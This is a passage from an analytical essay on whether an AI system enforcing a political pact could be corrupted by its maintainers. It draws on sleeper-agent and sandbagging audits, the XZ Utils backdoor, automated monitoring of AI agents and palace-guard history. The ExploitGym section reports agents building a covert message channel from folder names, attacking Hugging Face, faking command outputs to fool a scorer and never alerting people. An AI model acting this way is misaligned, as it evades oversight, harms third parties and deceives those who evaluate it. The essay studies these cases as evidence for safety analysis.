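If each test has a one-in-five chance of finding a hidden loyalty, the parties would do better to run eight different tests than to repeat one test eight times. Eight independent tests would find the loyalty with probability 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%, but repeated tests are rarely independent. A test that misses a loyalty in January will probably miss it again in April.

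Human auditors have had mixed results. Sheshadri and colleagues mention a 2025 exercise in which three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that had 160 working hours to decide which of five models were *sandbagging*, or hiding their real abilities. The team classified only one model correctly, which is worse than guessing would do on average. It missed one of the two sandbaggers and accused all three harmless models. When the rules let it retrain the models, it got two right. One team and five models are too few to estimate how often auditors fail in general, but the result shows that they can make false accusations. If the parties made the same mistake, they might reject a repair they needed or dismiss honest maintainers.

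Taylor and colleagues also found that retraining a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance. So retraining may remove hidden behaviour even when nobody can detect it. But to retrain the enforcer this way, somebody would have to know the correct behaviour in the relevant situation, and M normally does the retraining.

Two newer methods could help the parties because neither requires them to know what triggers the behaviour. Haselhorst and colleagues take a model they believe is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. They then look for other prompts on which the two models differ. For a reconstructed sleeper agent, their ranking of suspicious prompts scored 0.40, on a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.17. In the best case it scored 0.91. However, they had deliberately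 included some prompts close to the triggers, arguing that any large collection would contain such prompts.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, start instead from a guess about the behaviour. They train a small part of the suspect model on examples of it and measure how quickly the model learns, because a model that already has the behaviour tends to learn it faster. The method separated five models with hidden behaviour from their clean counterparts after ten other tests had failed. The parties could easily make the necessary guess, that the enforcer favours M. But Kane and colleagues haven't yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

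This makes premise 3 less certain than it first appears. Auditors who hold the weights, the training data and a clean model for comparison have a much better chance than auditors who can only ask questions. But if M decides what auditors may see, it can limit them to little more than asking questions.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

Outside the laboratory, a trusted maintainer planted a hidden flaw in XZ Utils, a free set of file-compression programs included in many versions of the Linux operating system. For years the project depended largely on one volunteer, Lasse Collin. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began to contribute useful work. Other accounts complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share the job, and Jia Tan eventually became a maintainer with the authority to publish new versions.

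In February and March 2024, Jia Tan published two versions containing a backdoor. On some Linux systems, the backdoor would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on other people's servers. Part of the malicious code was in the packages that users downloaded but not in the public repository, where most reviewers would have looked for changes. As with Thompson's compiler, people who read the public source code would not have seen everything that ran.

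Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft who had no role in XZ Utils, noticed that remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer and using more processing power than they should. He traced the delay to the new version and published his findings on 29 March, about five weeks after the first of the two releases. Linux distributors withdrew the affected versions within days, before those versions reached most of the stable systems that businesses rely on.

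The case supports premise 3 because nobody whose job was to review the software caught the backdoor. Freund was testing something else, and if the code had run a little faster, he might never have looked. We also can't infer from one discovered backdoor how many others remain undiscovered.

But the parties to a pact would be happy with the outcome, since an outsider, Freund, found the change and others undid it before it did much known damage. Freund could find it because he had the software on his own machine, could examine it without Jia Tan's permission, and knew how fast it normally ran. Distributors also tried new versions on test systems first, which gave him some time. An enforcer that M ran in secret, with a single working copy and no outside users, would have none of these advantages. If each party had a working copy and tried updates on a few unarmed drones first, the situation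 would be much closer to the XZ Utils case. The parties would also know who M's engineers were, whereas the person behind Jia Tan remains publicly unidentified.

### Breaking the enforcer and steering it unseen

A data-centre technician who shuts the enforcer down is in much the same position as the palace electrician. R, A and B all have an interest in replacing him, even if they agree on nothing else.

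An engineer who has hidden a rule in the model can wait to use it while the parties go on trusting the enforcer, and they may pay her well to maintain it. But each use risks exposing her. If she sends some of B's revenue to herself, B's accountants may find the gap, and an amount small enough to escape their attention doesn't give her much power. Governing in secret would be even harder, because appointments, budgets and arrests are public enough for the losing side to complain.

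A rule that does nothing until the night of a coup is much more dangerous. Until then, there is no missing money or disobedient drone to investigate, so the parties have to find the rule through audits. If B's accountants discover a small theft a year late, B can still demand the money back, but R gains nothing by discovering the hidden rule once the drones are guarding the palace for somebody else.

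## Whether an enforcer could do without human maintainers

If the parties could finish the enforcer and dismiss its engineers, nobody would be there in the third year to install a suspicious update. The parties could try this by *freezing* the enforcer, so that nobody can alter it after the handover, or by leaving its upkeep to other AI systems. If either worked, Premise 1 would be false.

### Freezing the enforcer

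Suppose R, A and B spend a year testing the enforcer and then destroy the keys that mark software updates as genuine. The drones still obey the enforcer but will never accept new software, so M can no longer add a rule that protects its members from arrest, and bribing or threatening M no longer achieves much.

By freezing the enforcer, the parties have also given up repairs. Large programs contain flaws that their makers never noticed, and nobody can fix one in a frozen enforcer after an attacker finds it. AI has made such flaws much easier to find. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software within weeks. The difficulty now is fixing them fast enough.

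If attackers had a one-in-ten chance each year of finding a flaw that let them take over the drones, the enforcer would have a 73% chance of surviving three years and a 35% chance of surviving ten. These odds are only an illustration, and the real ones would probably worsen with time, because attackers would keep learning after the enforcer had stopped learning.

A frozen enforcer would also face weapons and disputes that its builders did not foresee. A's officers might buy jamming equipment that the drones cannot resist. R might abolish a tax that it shares with B under the pact, and raise the same money through fees paid to a new state company. The enforcer would still apply the pact as written, so B would receive nothing from the fees, and R would have cheated B without breaching the terms.

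Hardware wears out even if the software never changes. Mechanics can replace rotors and chips from a stockpile, but the mechanics keep their power to block the enforcer, and the stockpile eventually runs out. If the manufacturer has stopped making the old chip, a newer one may need software that the enforcer cannot accept.

Freezing therefore suits a pact that has to last two or three years much better than one that should outlive its makers. But a predictable end undermines the pact early. If everybody expects the enforcer to fail in about its tenth year, A has a reason to arm in the ninth, which gives R a reason to move against A in the eighth.

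### The DAO affair

In 2016, investors in a fund called the DAO relied on its code being unalterable, but other people overrode it. The fund ran on Ethereum, a *blockchain*, or shared record of transactions that many computers keep in identical copies. It was a *smart contract*, a program that moves Ethereum's currency, ether, according to fixed rules. Normally nobody can edit such a program or reverse its payments.

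The DAO's code paid out money before it updated the balance, so an attacker could withdraw the same funds repeatedly. Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026) puts the loss at roughly $60 million, when all the ether in existence was worth about $1.5 billion. Ethereum's creator, Vitalik Buterin, announced the attack on 17 June. He explained in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability* (2016) that the ether had gone into a second fund of the same kind and that the attacker could not withdraw it immediately. The delay gave everyone else time to argue about what to do.

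They disagreed about whether anything had gone wrong, because the attacker had only used what the code allowed. A week later, Szilágyi (2016) reported in *DAO Wars* that some people doubted there was a problem to fix. Friendly hackers tried to steal the money back and partially succeeded, according to Fortune (2016). On 20 July the network adopted a *hard fork*, a change in its basic software that computers running the old version do not recognise. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that the fork moved about 12 million ether from the attacker's fund and the friendly hackers' fund into a contract that paid refunds. The developers had changed the underlying software that determines who owns what, and left the DAO's own code as it was.

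It is less clear who held power. The developers wrote the fork and, as Fortune reports, lobbied for it. Five days before it took effect, Wilcke (2016) wrote in *To fork or not to fork* that no single body, including the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the network's development, could make the decision. His post also specified the change that developers were already building into Geth, a program for running Ethereum. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the developers seem to have had real authority without formal authority, because they drafted the proposal and most users could not have checked the code.

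The developers still needed *miners*, the operators whose computers add transactions to the record. About 85% of them worked on the forked chain when it began. A large majority of miners could have stopped the fork by continuing to run the old software, though a single miner could not. Ordinary holders of ether had influence too, since miners earn little from a currency that nobody wants. In an online vote, 87% were in favour at the last count given in Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done*, but that figure leaves out holders who did not vote. In *Onward from the Hard Fork*, Buterin (2016) cited the vote and the choices of application builders when the Foundation committed its resources to the forked chain. Objectors kept the original record going as Ethereum Classic.

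So the developers had the most influence, but they could redirect the money only because most miners and many users went along. If they had written a fork that paid the 12 million ether to themselves, miners and users could have defeated it by not installing it. The parties to a pact would not have this protection if the drones install whatever M's key approves. The supporters of Ethereum Classic could leave because a ledger is easy to copy, but a dissatisfied party to the pact could not, since R and A cannot each keep their own version of the palace guard.

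The affair also shows that the parties would have to freeze more than the terms of the pact. Unalterable terms give little security if someone can change the software that runs them, or the code inside the chips that run that software. But the parties could not repair any layer they froze.

### The argument for institutions that run on AI

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's Forethought paper on very long-lived institutions describes a way an enforcer could be repaired without human maintainers. Most of the argument concerns an institution with fixed goals that already holds unchallenged military and economic power over the world, but several steps would matter to a pact in one country.

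Written rules leave out most of what their authors thought about unusual cases, so the institution would store AI minds that had discussed its purpose with the founders at length and could judge new cases. It would protect them from small hardware errors with *error correction*, which in its simplest form means storing several copies of everything and using the version most of them agree on. If each copy has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, a majority of three is wrong about three times in a million, and a majority of five about once in a hundred million. The same method can protect computations, and the extra computation it requires grows slowly as they get longer.

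Error correction fails when something damages all the copies together, as a meteor would if they shared a building. The institution would therefore keep its data, AI systems and spare resources in many distant places and replace any that it lost. Only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could then destroy them all. Deliberate action matters for a pact because, if M installs a bad update at every site, error correction will preserve it.

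The stored goals are useful only if the working AI systems pursue them. Finnveden and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to ensure this, but they think a dominant institution would find the problem easier than today's developers do. It would not need AI much more capable than people, and it could use slow and expensive methods because it could forbid competitors from deploying anything faster. It could also test copies of each system in thousands of simulated crises and examine their internal computations.

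AI systems would do all of the institution's maintenance. The institution would often reset them to a tested state to stop their goals from drifting as they learn. Fresh copies of the original judge would decide difficult cases after receiving the evidence in different orders. For research and engineering, Finnveden and colleagues suggest that some copies study a technical problem in depth while others that have spent much less time on it approve each new design.

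People would then lose their power over the institution. Regimes have fallen because soldiers or other essential supporters launched a coup or let one happen. If AI systems do the soldiers' work and also produce the energy and goods the institution needs, no human supporters are essential. Neither M nor the electricians would have blocking power, because refusing to work would not seriously harm the institution. People could still attack it, but it would be much stronger than they are and would have the resources to watch them all.

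Finnveden and colleagues call their arguments about preserving information and surviving disruption solid, and are somewhat less certain of those about giving AI the right goals and keeping those goals stable. They are especially confident that an institution could last for millions of years on Earth, because it could halt technological progress altogether. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they think stability for a trillion years is more likely than not to be possible, and that the arguments robustly support a probability of at least 20%.

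The parties to a pact cannot halt progress, because rival states will go on inventing weapons, so their enforcer has to keep learning. The main objection to the argument is that this learning could change the enforcer's goals, because an AI's goals may not be separable from the rest of its thinking. If the goals were stored separately, the system could learn anything without changing them. In people, values seem to be spread across many habits of thought, and new experience can shift them. The same may be true of AI. For example, an enforcer that studies new methods of subversion might gradually come to treat ordinary bargaining between A and B as a conspiracy, even though nobody has changed the pact's wording.

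Finnveden and colleagues raise this objection and answer it with the system of resets, fresh judges and supervision. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift this way. A majority vote among copies removes random drift well, but it cannot correct a mistake that all the copies make. Finnveden and colleagues also expect that when copies disagree, the institution could usually find the cause and modify the AI's design. Whoever modifies the design is a maintainer, and if that maintainer is an AI, it decides how its successors will read the pact.

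### How much of the upkeep AI does in 2026

AI systems already do a good deal of software maintenance. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Some of this work closely resembles M's. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The supervising engineer thought the job would have taken a person four years. In another case, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the faulty setting in about two hours.

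But an engineer gave Claude that problem. *When AI builds itself* says that people still set the goals and review the results, and that Claude remains much weaker at choosing what to work on. The company itself judges that fully self-directed AI development has not arrived.

Anthropic published a more detailed measure in September 2026, using a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. One level below full autonomy, the AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that none of the work was fully autonomous. An enforcer without human maintainers would need full autonomy, which means finding a problem, deciding what to do, testing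 a solution and deploying it without human involvement. The figures are Anthropic's own, though Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that the company plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees'.

People still supervise the work that Claude leads, but automatic systems do most of the monitoring of individual actions. About 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any time in August. An automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 that month. Each week, a separate system flagged roughly 100,000 records of agents' work for further automated review, and about 50 cases reached a person.

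Premise 1 remains true under such an arrangement, but M might need far fewer people. Those who read the 50 cases and set the monitor's rules would each have far more influence than an engineer in a large team that wrote its own code. They would also find it easier to act together, because a plot among five people is easier to keep secret than one among two hundred. Partial automation could therefore strengthen premise 4 before full automation makes premise 1 false.

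Physical upkeep is much further from automation. Anthropic's figures cover research and software, not repairs such as replacing a failed cooling pump or a drone's cracked rotor. People still run chip factories and power stations, and Anthropic lists chip production, electricity grids and energy among the things that could slow AI progress. An enforcer that needed no people would have to control machines to do all this work and other machines to repair them. For now, suppliers and mechanics would keep their blocking power even if Claude or a similar system did everything that M's programmers do.

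### Whether AI maintainers would check one another

AI systems that replaced M would need supervision, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would have other AI systems provide most of it. Some support comes from an experiment Anthropic describes on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, as a trusted older model might have to supervise a new one. Researchers measured progress as the share closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while a team of AI agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours. But the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and the scoring rules.

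An incident in July 2026 gives a reason for pessimism. OpenAI, another AI company, had launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which each had to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden code. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, found that one agent had set up an unauthorised message board, which about 1,200 agents used to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files within days. The agents all fetched software from the same store, where they could create folders, and they used the folder names as messages.

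Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible by the intended method, so they worked together to cheat. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly hoping to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One called it malicious and stayed out. Another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner from a hijacked account, and the agent that had asked for permission obeyed. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did.

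The agents did check one another. They used vetoes and stop orders to protect their shared projects, and at least 19 posted cryptographic keys so that others could confirm who had sent a message. But these checks mostly served the group's own aims. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records the investigators examined contained false outputs, because agents had found a way to run one command while appearing to run another. The examples were small tests, apparently meant to fool the scoring program. An AI auditor that relied on such records to supervise an enforcer's maintenance could miss a forbidden change.

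Most of the agents were copies of a single internal model. Greenblatt (2026) estimates in a separate summary that the other model accounted for about 5% of the activity. Suppose five AI maintainers vote on every update and each has a 10% chance of approving a bad one. A majority approves a bad update about 0.9% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 10% of the time if they all make the same mistakes, which is no better than having one maintainer.

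AI auditors would not necessarily side with the systems they audit. Nobody had told the ExploitGym agents to watch one another, and they had been given impossible tasks and a reason to cheat. Few people would set up a maintenance team that way. Most of the agents that OpenAI launched never joined the board, perhaps because they never found it. The investigators also had only six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI to read the records, so they may have missed agents that behaved better or worse. Anthropic's monitors show that AI can block some of what other AI systems try to do, although a count of blocked actions does not show how many harmful ones got through. Still, the parties could not safely assume that AI maintainers would check one another just because there were many of them in separate compartments.

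### Where the power goes when the maintainers leave

If the enforcer could maintain itself exactly as its builders intended, its original designers would have a great deal of power, but only before the handover. Whatever they put into the system would stay there, including any secret loyalty, which each generation of AI would pass to the next. This arrangement would still help the parties, because they could concentrate their inspections on the period before they give up their weapons, when each can refuse to sign unless its own engineers are satisfied. With human maintainers, they would have to repeat the inspection after every update. But if the designers deceived them during that period, or made a mistake, the parties would have no later opportunity to correct it.

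If the enforcer also rewrites its own software and interprets the pact in new situations, power passes to the AI. It has real authority because nobody else can tell whether an update was necessary. If its goals remain those of the pact, it has no reason to exploit this, and the parties may be better off than they were with M. If its goals change, it could betray them, and they would have fewer remedies than they had against M. R could threaten to imprison an engineer, and B could outbid whoever had bribed one, but threats and money may not influence an AI with different goals.

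Nobody might be able to redirect a frozen enforcer, but its mechanics could still stop it, and the first person to find a serious flaw could take it over. Power would also shift towards the party best at finding gaps in the terms, as R did when he replaced the tax with fees.

If nobody found a flaw or a gap, the original bargain would continue. Thirty years later, A might consist of a dozen retired officers who still received a third of the state's revenue. R's successor and B would have good reason to renegotiate, and A might accept a smaller share in exchange for a guarantee that its members' children could inherit it. But even if all three agreed on the new terms, they would have nobody to install them.

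## Palace guards and administrators who chose rulers

The parties to a pact would need human maintainers for some time, so they would want to know how people in such a position tend to use it. Nobody has yet maintained an AI that enforces a pact, but rulers have long depended on guards who stood between them and everyone else, and on officials who handled their money and letters. Some of these guards and officials killed their rulers and chose the successors. If M's engineers are in a similar position, these cases support premise 4, that maintainers can act together and gain by it.

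### Claudius and the Praetorian Guard

Rome's Praetorian Guard began as the bodyguard of the first emperor, Augustus, and later installed and overthrew several of his successors, as de la Bédoyère recounts in *The Praetorian Guard*. Its several thousand men had a fortified camp on the edge of the city, and the legions that could have beaten them were on distant frontiers.

In January 41, a group led by Cassius Chaerea, an officer of the guard, murdered the emperor Caligula. The Senate met to restore the republic, and four regiments took its side. The other guardsmen met separately. According to Josephus, in *The Antiquities of the Jews*, they decided that a republic could not manage so large a state and would not benefit them. They also expected to suffer if somebody became emperor without their help, so they needed a candidate quickly.

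After Caligula was killed, the guards found his uncle Claudius hiding in the palace. Claudius had taken no part in the plot, and he begged for his life when a guardsman called Gratus recognised him in the dark. The guards carried him to their camp. Josephus writes that they expected Claudius to regard the throne as their gift and pay them for it. Claudius gave each man 5,000 drachmae, or about 20,000 sesterces. Suetonius, in *Divus Claudius*, puts the promise at 15,000 sesterces, roughly five years' pay, and calls Claudius the first of the Caesars to buy the soldiers' allegiance.

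The Senate's support disappeared overnight. Only about a hundred senators came to the next meeting, and their own soldiers demanded an emperor. When Chaerea tried to change the soldiers' minds, they drew their swords, picked up their standards and went over to Claudius. In Josephus's account, this left the Senate with nobody to defend it.

The guards had made Claudius emperor, but they did not rule. He chose their new commander and governed for thirteen years. He also had Chaerea executed for murdering Caligula. Claudius's advisers thought the murder a glorious deed, but they wanted to discourage anyone from repeating it.

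### The sale of the throne and the new guard

In 193 the new emperor Pertinax promised each guardsman 12,000 sesterces and paid the guard with money raised partly by selling his predecessor's furniture. But he also stopped the soldiers from plundering, and 87 days into his reign about two hundred of them marched to the palace and killed him.

Cassius Dio, a senator then in Rome, describes what followed in his *Roman History* (1927 translation). Pertinax's father-in-law, Sulpicianus, was already inside the guards' camp, asking them to make him emperor. A rich senator, Didius Julianus, came to the gate and bid against him, while soldiers carried the offers back and forth. When Sulpicianus reached 20,000 sesterces per soldier, Julianus raised the offer by 5,000 in a single bid, shouting the figure and showing it on his fingers. He also warned the guards that Sulpicianus might avenge Pertinax,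 and they let Julianus in.

The story of the auction may be embellished. The life of Julianus in the *Historia Augusta*, a later and less reliable collection, describes no auction. In that version, Julianus makes promises from outside the wall and writes on placards that he will restore the good name of Commodus, the emperor before Pertinax. In both versions, the guards choose the man who seemed safer for them. The later one adds that Julianus appointed two new commanders on the guards' recommendation, so they also had a say in who supervised them.

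The guards who had made Julianus emperor could not defend Rome for him. The governors of Britain, Pannonia and Syria each had three legions and wanted the throne. Septimius Severus, the governor of Pannonia, on the Danube, reached Italy first. Julianus prepared for a siege, but Dio and his fellow senators sometimes laughed at the preparations because the guards had grown soft and the war elephants threw off their drivers. Severus then wrote to the guards, promising them safety if they handed over Pertinax's killers and kept the peace. They arrested the killers, and the Senate condemned Julianus to death after a reign of 66 days.

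The guards had believed a promise that Severus would have no reason to keep once he held Rome. Kingmakers face this commitment problem once they have no hold over the winner. Herodian says in the second book of his history that Severus secretly offered the guards' officers rewards and told the men to come out of their camp unarmed, as they did for festivals. His legions then surrounded them. According to Cassius Dio, Severus executed the men who had killed Pertinax, took the others' weapons and horses, and banished them from Rome.

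Severus kept the guard but filled it with soldiers from all the legions, whereas earlier emperors had recruited from Italy and a few nearby provinces. *Aspects of the Severan Field Army* (Cowan, 2002) finds that the minimum term of service rose to 18 years. The new men owed their places to Severus, and he died of illness in 211. But the guard's commander, Macrinus, arranged the murder of Severus's son Caracalla in 217 and took the throne, and guardsmen killed Elagabalus in 222 and two joint emperors in 238. The guard had kept its position despite the change of men, and lost it only in 312, when Constantine disbanded the guard after it had fought for his rival.

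### The Turkish guards at Samarra

The Abbasid caliphs, who ruled much of the Islamic world from Iraq, tried to avoid this danger by recruiting outsiders. In the early ninth century al-Mu'tasim built up a guard of Turkish soldiers, many of them bought as slaves, who had no relatives or followers in Iraq. In 836 he moved with them to a new capital at Samarra.

By 861 his son al-Mutawakkil was trying to reduce the Turkish commanders' power. He had ordered officials to seize one commander's estates and had humiliated his own heir, al-Muntasir, who had as much to fear from him as the Turks did. That December, Turkish guardsmen killed the caliph, and al-Muntasir succeeded him. When al-Muntasir died six months later, the commanders passed over al-Mutawakkil's other sons, who might have wanted revenge, and chose their cousin al-Musta'in.

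The guards soon split. Rival soldiers killed one leading Turk, Utamish, after he became chief minister and took money from the treasury for himself. In 865 al-Musta'in fled to Baghdad with two other commanders. The guards who stayed in Samarra released one of the passed-over sons, al-Mu'tazz, from prison, made him caliph and besieged Baghdad until al-Musta'in abdicated. But al-Mu'tazz ran out of money, and his unpaid soldiers deposed him in 869 and killed his successor a year later.

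The guards' power came from their weapons and their closeness to the caliph. They took offices and revenue, but they still needed a caliph to pay them and give legitimate orders. Al-Muwaffaq, the brother of a new caliph, ended the turmoil in the 870s without disbanding the guard. He was on good terms with its officers, took command of the army and led it in a long war against rebels in southern Iraq. This kept the soldiers busy and paid, but the caliph became his brother's figurehead.

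### The Frankish mayors of the palace

In the Frankish kingdoms of western Europe, the mayor of the palace managed the royal household. He controlled the royal estates, influenced the king's gifts of land and decided who could see the king. Several kings came to the throne as children, and mayors governed for them. By 687, when Pepin of Herstal defeated his rivals in battle, his family had large estates and armed followers of its own.

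Unlike the Praetorians, the mayors ended up ruling. When the king died in 737, Pepin's son Charles Martel left the throne empty and ran the kingdom himself for four years. But taking the royal title was harder. Rival Franks had captured and executed an earlier mayor, Grimoald, after he put his own son on a throne in the 650s. Charles's sons faced revolts after his death, so in 743 they made Childeric III, another member of the old royal family, king.

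One of these sons, also called Pepin, took the throne in 751. He asked Pope Zachary whether it was right for the Franks to have kings without power, and the pope replied that the man with the power should be king. Frankish nobles elected Pepin, bishops anointed him, and Childeric went to a monastery. About a century after Grimoald's failure, the mayors had turned their real authority into formal authority, and their rule as mayors ended because they no longer needed the office. Most of the surviving accounts come from writers loyal to Pepin's family, who had good reason to make the old kings look useless.

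### The Tang eunuchs

China's Tang emperors gave command of their palace armies to eunuchs, the servants who seemed least able to replace them. In 783 mutinous troops drove Emperor Dezong from his capital, and eunuchs were among the few who stayed with him. In 796 he put eunuchs in formal command of the Shence Army, the strongest force near the capital. Eunuchs also carried messages between the emperor and his ministers and ran the palace treasury.

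Tang eunuchs could not found a dynasty, but they could choose which prince took the throne. Eunuchs murdered Emperor Jingzong in the winter of 826–827 and picked most of the emperors who followed. In 835 ministers of Emperor Wenzong tried to kill the eunuch leaders by inviting them to see some dew in a courtyard where soldiers were hiding. The eunuchs noticed the soldiers and carried off the emperor, and their troops killed more than a thousand people. Wenzong later complained that his household slaves controlled him.

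Elites deposed five of the twelve late Tang emperors, according to the Fairbank Center's *How an Emperor Can Lose His Power*. But the traditional histories come mostly from scholars who despised eunuchs. The historian Hoeckelmann argues that eunuchs from great families, and the many posts the court created for them, helped keep the late Tang regime stable. The eunuchs had an interest in preserving the dynasty, even if they acted against particular emperors.

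Their hold ended in 903, when the warlord Zhu Wen, an ally of the chief minister, massacred hundreds of them. The massacre freed the emperor from his guards but left him with no protection against Zhu Wen, who murdered him the following year and replaced the dynasty with his own in 907.

### How often insiders brought rulers down

We can't tell from these stories how common such events were. Ramos, Costa and colleagues (2020), in *Power laws in the Roman Empire*, found that assassins killed almost 40% of Rome's emperors up to 395. The risk of violent death was highest just after an emperor took power and fell steadily over the next thirteen years. Emperors who inherited the throne lasted longer than others, perhaps because they owed less to the people who installed them.

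A Smithsonian Magazine article on Christian and Elbourne (2018), *Shocks to military support and subsequent assassinations in Ancient Rome*, gives a lower figure of one emperor in five killed by his own subjects. Christian and Elbourne found that low rainfall along the north-eastern frontier predicted more assassinations, and they suggest that hungry troops mutinied and weakened the emperor's support. Those soldiers were hundreds of miles from the palace, so a murdered emperor was not necessarily killed by his guards.

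In *What Can the Chinese Communist Party Learn from Chinese Emperors?*, Wang tallies how 282 Chinese emperors left office. Just over half died naturally. Elites murdered, deposed or otherwise forced out 76 (27%), while civil wars removed 32 and foreign wars seven. Wang's explanation is that insiders, unlike a peasant rebel who reaches the capital, know where the arsenals, files, maps and treasuries are. The same explanation would apply to M.

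*A Quantitative History of Regicide in China* (Chen and Lin, 2026) uses a much longer list, of 1,948 rulers in 448 states, and finds that 35.7% died unnaturally. Peasant uprisings caused only 1.4% of these deaths, and relatives, trusted ministers and invading armies caused the rest. Rulers who came to the throne under a regency of ministers were at greater risk, while those who had appointed a successor were at lower risk.

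European monarchs were safer. Eisner's *Killing Kings* covers 1,513 of them between 600 and 1800 and finds that 15% were murdered. Most often the killer wanted the throne for himself or his candidate. Killings by rival rulers were the next most common.

Together these counts are good evidence that people close to a ruler were more dangerous to him than the general population was. They are much weaker evidence for the kingmaker comparison, because most of them group ambitious brothers with palace guards, and none shows how often a guard that removed one ruler also chose the next.

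### Guards who stayed loyal

On 10 August 1792, a revolutionary crowd and armed militia attacked the Tuileries Palace in Paris. King Louis XVI had already left, but about 900 of his Swiss Guards were still there and fought until he ordered them to stop. Roughly 600 died, many after surrendering. They could have saved themselves by changing sides early, as other troops at the palace did.

Basil II established the Varangian Guard of the Byzantine emperors in 988 with warriors from Kievan Rus. For most of its history the guard was known for loyalty, though it had lapses, notably in 1042, when Varangians joined the revolt that overthrew Michael V. In 1081, when the rebel general Alexios Komnenos was looking for a way into Constantinople, an adviser told him not to approach the Varangians, according to his daughter Anna, because they regarded loyalty to the emperor as an inheritance from their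 fathers. Alexios instead bribed the German troops on another part of the wall and overthrew the emperor despite the Varangians' loyalty.

Guards who killed nobody are easy to overlook because they gave chroniclers nothing to write about. Anyone who picks examples from famous stories will mostly pick guards who killed somebody, and will overestimate how often guards do so. Correcting this *selection bias* requires counting the occasions when a guard could have acted and did not.

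The Praetorians or their commanders helped to kill roughly ten emperors in the 338 years between Augustus's accession and the guard's end, or about one every 34 years. An emperor was very unlikely to die at their hands on any particular night, but if the risk were the same every year, the chance of at least one such murder during a thirty-year pact would be about 59%. The actual murders clustered in civil wars and after disputed successions, so a pact might survive several quiet decades and then be in great danger within a few months.

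Counting murders can also understate a guard's power. A guard may win a pay rise by showing displeasure, or an emperor may drop an unpopular reform because he remembers Pertinax's murder, and neither case adds to the count. Loyal behaviour may also reflect good pay or a lack of opportunity rather than devotion. Political scientists have used formal models and modern data on coups to study the larger question of why people who could seize power often don't.

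### How far AI maintainers resemble them

Like the guards, M is close to power. It knows when the parties inspect the drones and which alarms they ignore, much as a guard knew when the emperor slept. M may also have a monopoly. The Praetorians could name emperors while no comparable force was near Rome, but they lost that ability within weeks of Severus's legions entering Italy. A standby team could end M's monopoly in the same way.

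Dependence on the ruler strengthens the comparison. Emperors and caliphs recruited outsiders because men with no followers of their own would need their employer. The Turks needed a caliph, but not al-Mutawakkil in particular. M's engineers, whose skills may be worth little elsewhere, would likewise depend on the enforcer more than on R. They might even defend it against everyone who made the pact, since M would have the most to lose if R, A and B agreed to end the pact and retire the enforcer. The Praetorians opposed a republic in AD 41 partly because they saw no advantage in one.

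The most obvious difference from palace guards is that technicians carry no arms. During the civil war that followed Severus's accession, an engineer named Priscus designed most of the machines that defended Byzantium against him. Dio reports that Severus's side condemned Priscus to death for this, but that Severus spared him for his skill and used him in later sieges. That skill gave Priscus no say in who ruled, and many maintainers would be in the same position.

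Still, people without weapons can help those who have them. The freedmen who ran Pertinax's palace hated him as much as the guards did, but Dio says they were unarmed and so did not rebel. When the two hundred guardsmen arrived, the freedmen opened every door. Julianus concluded that locks would have saved Pertinax, and fitted the palace with strong gates. An engineer who can only let the drones' credentials expire could similarly remove an obstacle for A's officers. An engineer who can redirect the drones could use them as weapons, so being unarmed would hardly matter.

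M's staff may also work in several cities or countries, which weakens the comparison on premise 4. The guards in 41 could meet within hours of the murder, whereas engineers who are far apart would probably have to plot through messages that the parties might intercept. But distance also protects the engineers, because R cannot surround a contractor's employees in another country the way Severus surrounded the guard in a field.

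Technicians have no claim to rule, but neither did most palace guards. The Praetorians looked for a member of Caligula's family to succeed him, and the Tang eunuchs always needed a prince to put on the throne. A group without a claim is less likely to rule in person, but it can still choose who does. The mayors of the palace eventually became kings themselves, which suggests that a group can overcome the lack of a claim, though it took them generations and the help of a pope.

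Other differences could make M more dangerous than a palace guard. Soldiers could choose a ruler but had to get their money from him, which is why an empty treasury was fatal to al-Mu'tazz. The eunuchs were harder to dislodge, perhaps because they controlled soldiers, messages and a treasury. The enforcer would combine force and money in one system, which M would maintain.

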